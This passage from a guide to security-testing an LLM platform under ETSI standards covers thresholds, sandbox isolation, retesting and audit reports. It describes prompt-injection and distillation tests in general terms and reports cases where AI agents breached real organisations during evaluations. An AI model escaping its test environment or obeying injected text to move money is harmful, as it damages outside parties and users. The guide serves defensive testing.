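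Other thresholds need different justifications. In the distillation example, the control student solved 58% of the tasks. Suppose the platform also sells a small, cheap model that solves 62%. A copy that matched this model could take its customers, so the limit on the gain from the endpoint's answers is four points. The gain without reasoning traces was INCONCLUSIVE against that limit. Cutting its margin of error from three points to below one would take more than nine times as many tasks, over 18,000 instead of 2,000.

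If callers to voice assistants tend to hang up after two seconds of silence, then the limit on time to first token is two seconds in the test with clients that send compute-heavy requests. The threshold for cache sharing between customers is zero because it usually comes from a configuration mistake, and one mistake exposes every customer on that route.

The plan has no good estimate of the loss when a customer gets the model to write forbidden text. It reuses the 10% figure for direct attacks, and the platform should disclose that this figure has weaker support than the others.

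ETSI lets System Operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk (provision 5.1.3-1.3). A platform with a high tolerance can therefore set loose thresholds and still claim to conform.

### Permission and isolation

Most of the tests need a copy of the service that matches the live one. The laboratory compares the two configurations, then sends the same 1,000 harmless requests to both and investigates any difference in refusals, limits or output fields. A copy with a tenth of the hardware needs a tenth of the normal traffic and one hostile API key instead of ten. Smaller systems tend to have longer queues when using the same share of their capacity, because peaks in demand average out less, so the copy will probably perform slightly worse than the live service.

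Provision 5.2.2-3 allows non-public training data only in training and development environments, so the laboratory can't put this data on the test copy to look for memorised records. It has to send the outputs to the development environment and compare them with the data there.

The platform also needs written consent from its suppliers. A cloud host may mistake a load test for an attack and suspend the account. Model suppliers often forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, as the distillation test does. The platform can waive that rule for its own model, but a shop running the test on its supplier's model would need an exception. Each letter of consent should name the accounts, the dates, the highest request rate, the permitted tests and a contact who can be reached by phone during testing.

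It is easier to get this consent before signing a contract. Provision 5.2.2-6 recommends that contracts with cloud services support compliance, and ETSI suggests that these contracts cover audits. In one of its examples, a chatbot company switches model providers after the old one refuses to put security terms in the contract.

The laboratory checks that the test environment is isolated before the first attack, because the injection tests give a model tools and try to make it misuse them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated (METR, *Brief independent investigation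 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

A tester inside the test environment tries to open a page on an outside server, look up an unusual domain name, install a public software package and send an email. Every attempt has to fail. The tester repeats the check each day and after every configuration change. The simulated tools use passwords that work nowhere else, and the web search tool reads a saved set of pages.

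The laboratory stops a test if:

- anything from the test environment reaches an outside address;
- the live service's error rate stays above 0.5% for a minute;
- an answer contains a real person's data;
- the bill passes the agreed limit;
- the platform, the cloud host or a supplier asks it to stop.

The laboratory and the platform each name one person who can stop everything, and they rehearse it once before the tests begin.

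Some test results are themselves sensitive. Provision 5.2.1-4 lists test data alongside training data as an example of sensitive data, so working attack prompts need protection too. Provision 5.5.1-2 requires anyone who decommissions a model to involve the Data Custodians, the people who control permissions for the data, and to delete it securely. This requirement arguably covers the student model from the distillation test.

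Deleting everything would make the result impossible to check. The laboratory can delete the student model and its own copy of the answers, while the platform, which produced the answers, keeps an encrypted copy for an agreed period. TS 104 008 requires an explicit retention period for such evidence.

### Who runs which test

The platform and the shop each have to test their own system, preferably with independent testers. The platform's own staff have to run some tests, such as those for memorised records and hidden size. An outside team is better suited to the prompt attacks, because the people who built a filter tend to try the attacks they had in mind when building it. An outsider should also relabel a sample of the judge's decisions.

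Independent testers may have little say over the thresholds. Under TS 104 008, the company that owns the system defines the scope, the measures and the criteria, and an outside assessor verifies or accepts them. An assessor who thinks a threshold is too loose should therefore say so before testing.

The shop doesn't control the model, but it can test more than it might expect.

| Subject | What the shop can test | What it needs from the platform |
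|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Its complete assistant, with its own tools and instructions | Results for the model alone, with the number of attempts and the filters in use |
| Confidential text | Whether visitors can extract its system prompt | Results of the test for memorised records |
| Shared caches | The exact route that its requests take | Which customers share a cache |
| Copying | Whether visitors can use the assistant as free access to the model | A list of output fields, and notice when it changes |
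| Load | Its limits per visitor, and its fallback | Results with hostile keys, and the capacity it can count on |
| Stolen keys | Whether it notices unusual spending | How quickly the platform sends a warning |

Provision 5.2.5-3 recommends that Developers share their findings with System Operators. In ETSI's example, the fraud-detection company tells its customers that the model rejects fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a seller the cardholder has already used legitimately. A shop can act on that, for example by checking large payments to familiar sellers. An overall success rate would be much less useful to it.

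Provision 5.2.3-3 goes further and requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The guide is more lenient and suggests that the chatbot company either consult outside evaluations of its provider or run its own tests. The wording of the standard supports the stricter reading, under which reading a system card is not enough because it doesn't involve re-running any evaluations.

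### When to test again

EN 304 223 recommends new tests after a "major" update (provision 5.4.1-2) but doesn't define "major", so the test plan lists the updates that trigger new tests. The guide's examples of major updates are a new model version with additional API endpoints, a large round of retraining on new data, and a chatbot's switch to a new version of its provider's model.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
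|---|---|
| New weights, including further training | All |
| New filter, or a new blocking score | Direct attacks, indirect injection, refusals, recovery |
| New output field or customer setting | Distillation, hidden size, routes |
| New tool | Indirect injection, with a count of tokens per request |
| New server software or hardware | Shared cache, costly clients, malformed requests, recovery |
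| New region, key type or gateway rule | Routes, limits, shared cache, logging |
| A published attack that works on similar models | The test it concerns, with the new attack added |

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 already requires a fresh threat analysis for any new or updated setting, so the platform can use that analysis to decide which row applies.

A smaller set of automated tests can run on every release with little human work. These tests cover routes, limits, the shared cache, malformed requests, logging and refusals, and they replay every attack that has worked before. Any failure in this set stops the release. The full plan runs at least once a year, even if nothing has changed, because attacks improve.

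The shop also needs warning of model updates. Provision 5.4.1-3 recommends that Developers give System Operators preview access and versioned APIs. ETSI suggests at least a month's notice of updates, with a month to try out the changes, which the shop can use to repeat its injection tests on the new version.

### What continuous auditing adds

ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008 in January with the argument that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. The specification isn't specific to EN 304 223. It takes any set of requirements and turns them into measurements that software can repeat. For indirect injection, the steps would be:

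1. Requirement: the system withstands adversarial attacks (provision 5.1.2-2).
2. Quality dimension: cybersecurity.
3. Risk: a hostile email makes an assistant pay out money.
4. Measurable requirement: attackers break no more than 10% of cases within 100 attempts.
5. Metric: the share of broken cases, in percent.
6. Measurement: a script replays the cases and looks for refunds in the simulated order system.

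The platform records all this in a human-readable file that also configures the assessment software. The software collects results, compares them with the thresholds and reports the outcome. An assessment runs whenever the platform deploys a new model, at a stated frequency in between, and in response to events such as a security anomaly. If results miss a threshold, the platform has to revoke or adjust its claim of conformity.

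Under the specification, the plan has to state a frequency for each requirement and identify the sources of uncertainty in each measurement method, including random outputs. If the testing tool itself contains AI, the uncertainty assessment has to cover that AI too, which would include a judge model's errors.

A customer can also use a supplier's results in its own assessment. The shop's software could query the platform's latest status automatically, an arrangement ETSI calls a "chain of assurance". The shop would then rely on the platform's thresholds, which may not suit it.

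Automation works best for the tests in the release set. People still need to search for new attacks, which a weekly replay of old ones would miss.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An endpoint exactly on its threshold has up to a 5% chance of a FAIL in each run, and up to a 93% chance of at least one FAIL in 52 weekly runs. If the platform withdraws its claim only after two FAILs in a row, the chance of a false alarm over those 52 runs drops to about 11%, but the platform takes at least a week longer to react to a real problem.

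TS 104 008 also describes certificates that a certification body could renew or revoke automatically based on a continuous stream of evidence. The provider would supply this evidence and be liable for its integrity. The certification body would still need to send some of its own test requests from accounts the provider doesn't recognise.

### The report

The test report should let another laboratory repeat the work. It gives:

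- the scope as tested, including every difference between the copy and the live service;
- what the testers knew, and the query budget for each test;
- the raw counts behind every rate, such as "9 of 200 cases within 100 attempts";
- the judge's error rates, and the results of the controls;
- the threshold and verdict for each test, with the calculation behind the threshold;
- any departure from the plan, and the reason;
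- where the evidence is, who can see it and when the platform will delete it.

The test report should give a separate verdict for each test instead of one overall verdict, and identify which verdicts rest on a "shall" requirement. Six of the tests rely on samples or measurements that vary by chance. An endpoint exactly on the threshold in all six could fail at least one about a quarter of the time, and under ETSI's rule for devices, one failure would fail the whole product. TS 104 008 uses the labels compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. An INCONCLUSIVE result fits none of these, and the platform shouldn't record it as partial compliance, because the endpoint may be entirely safe or clearly unsafe.

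Under ETSI's approach, the developer gets the full test documentation, the assessor gets the test protocols, results and audit logs, and the public gets a summary. Adversarial texts that still work against the live model belong only in the developer's and assessor's versions.

The platform can't fix everything that the laboratory finds. ETSI notes in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls. If Developers can't resolve a threat, provision 5.1.3-2 requires them to tell System Operators, who have to tell End-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it.

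This duty applies whether the endpoint passes or fails. If attackers broke nine of the 200 cases, the endpoint passed, but the platform still has to disclose any of those nine weaknesses that it can't fix. For the LLM platform, ETSI suggests putting known risks and their mitigations in the public API documentation. An entry might read: "Text in an email can make the model call a tool without the user's consent. Filters reduce this but don't prevent it. Require a person to approve any action that moves money or deletes data." A shop can use this to decide which actions to restrict. Publishing it gives attackers almost no new information, since indirect injection is widely known.

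The exact texts that worked are more sensitive. The platform can share them under a confidentiality agreement with customers who run similar assistants, so that those customers can repeat the test on their own systems. The shop then has to warn the employees who use the assistant, and an assessor can ask to see that warning.
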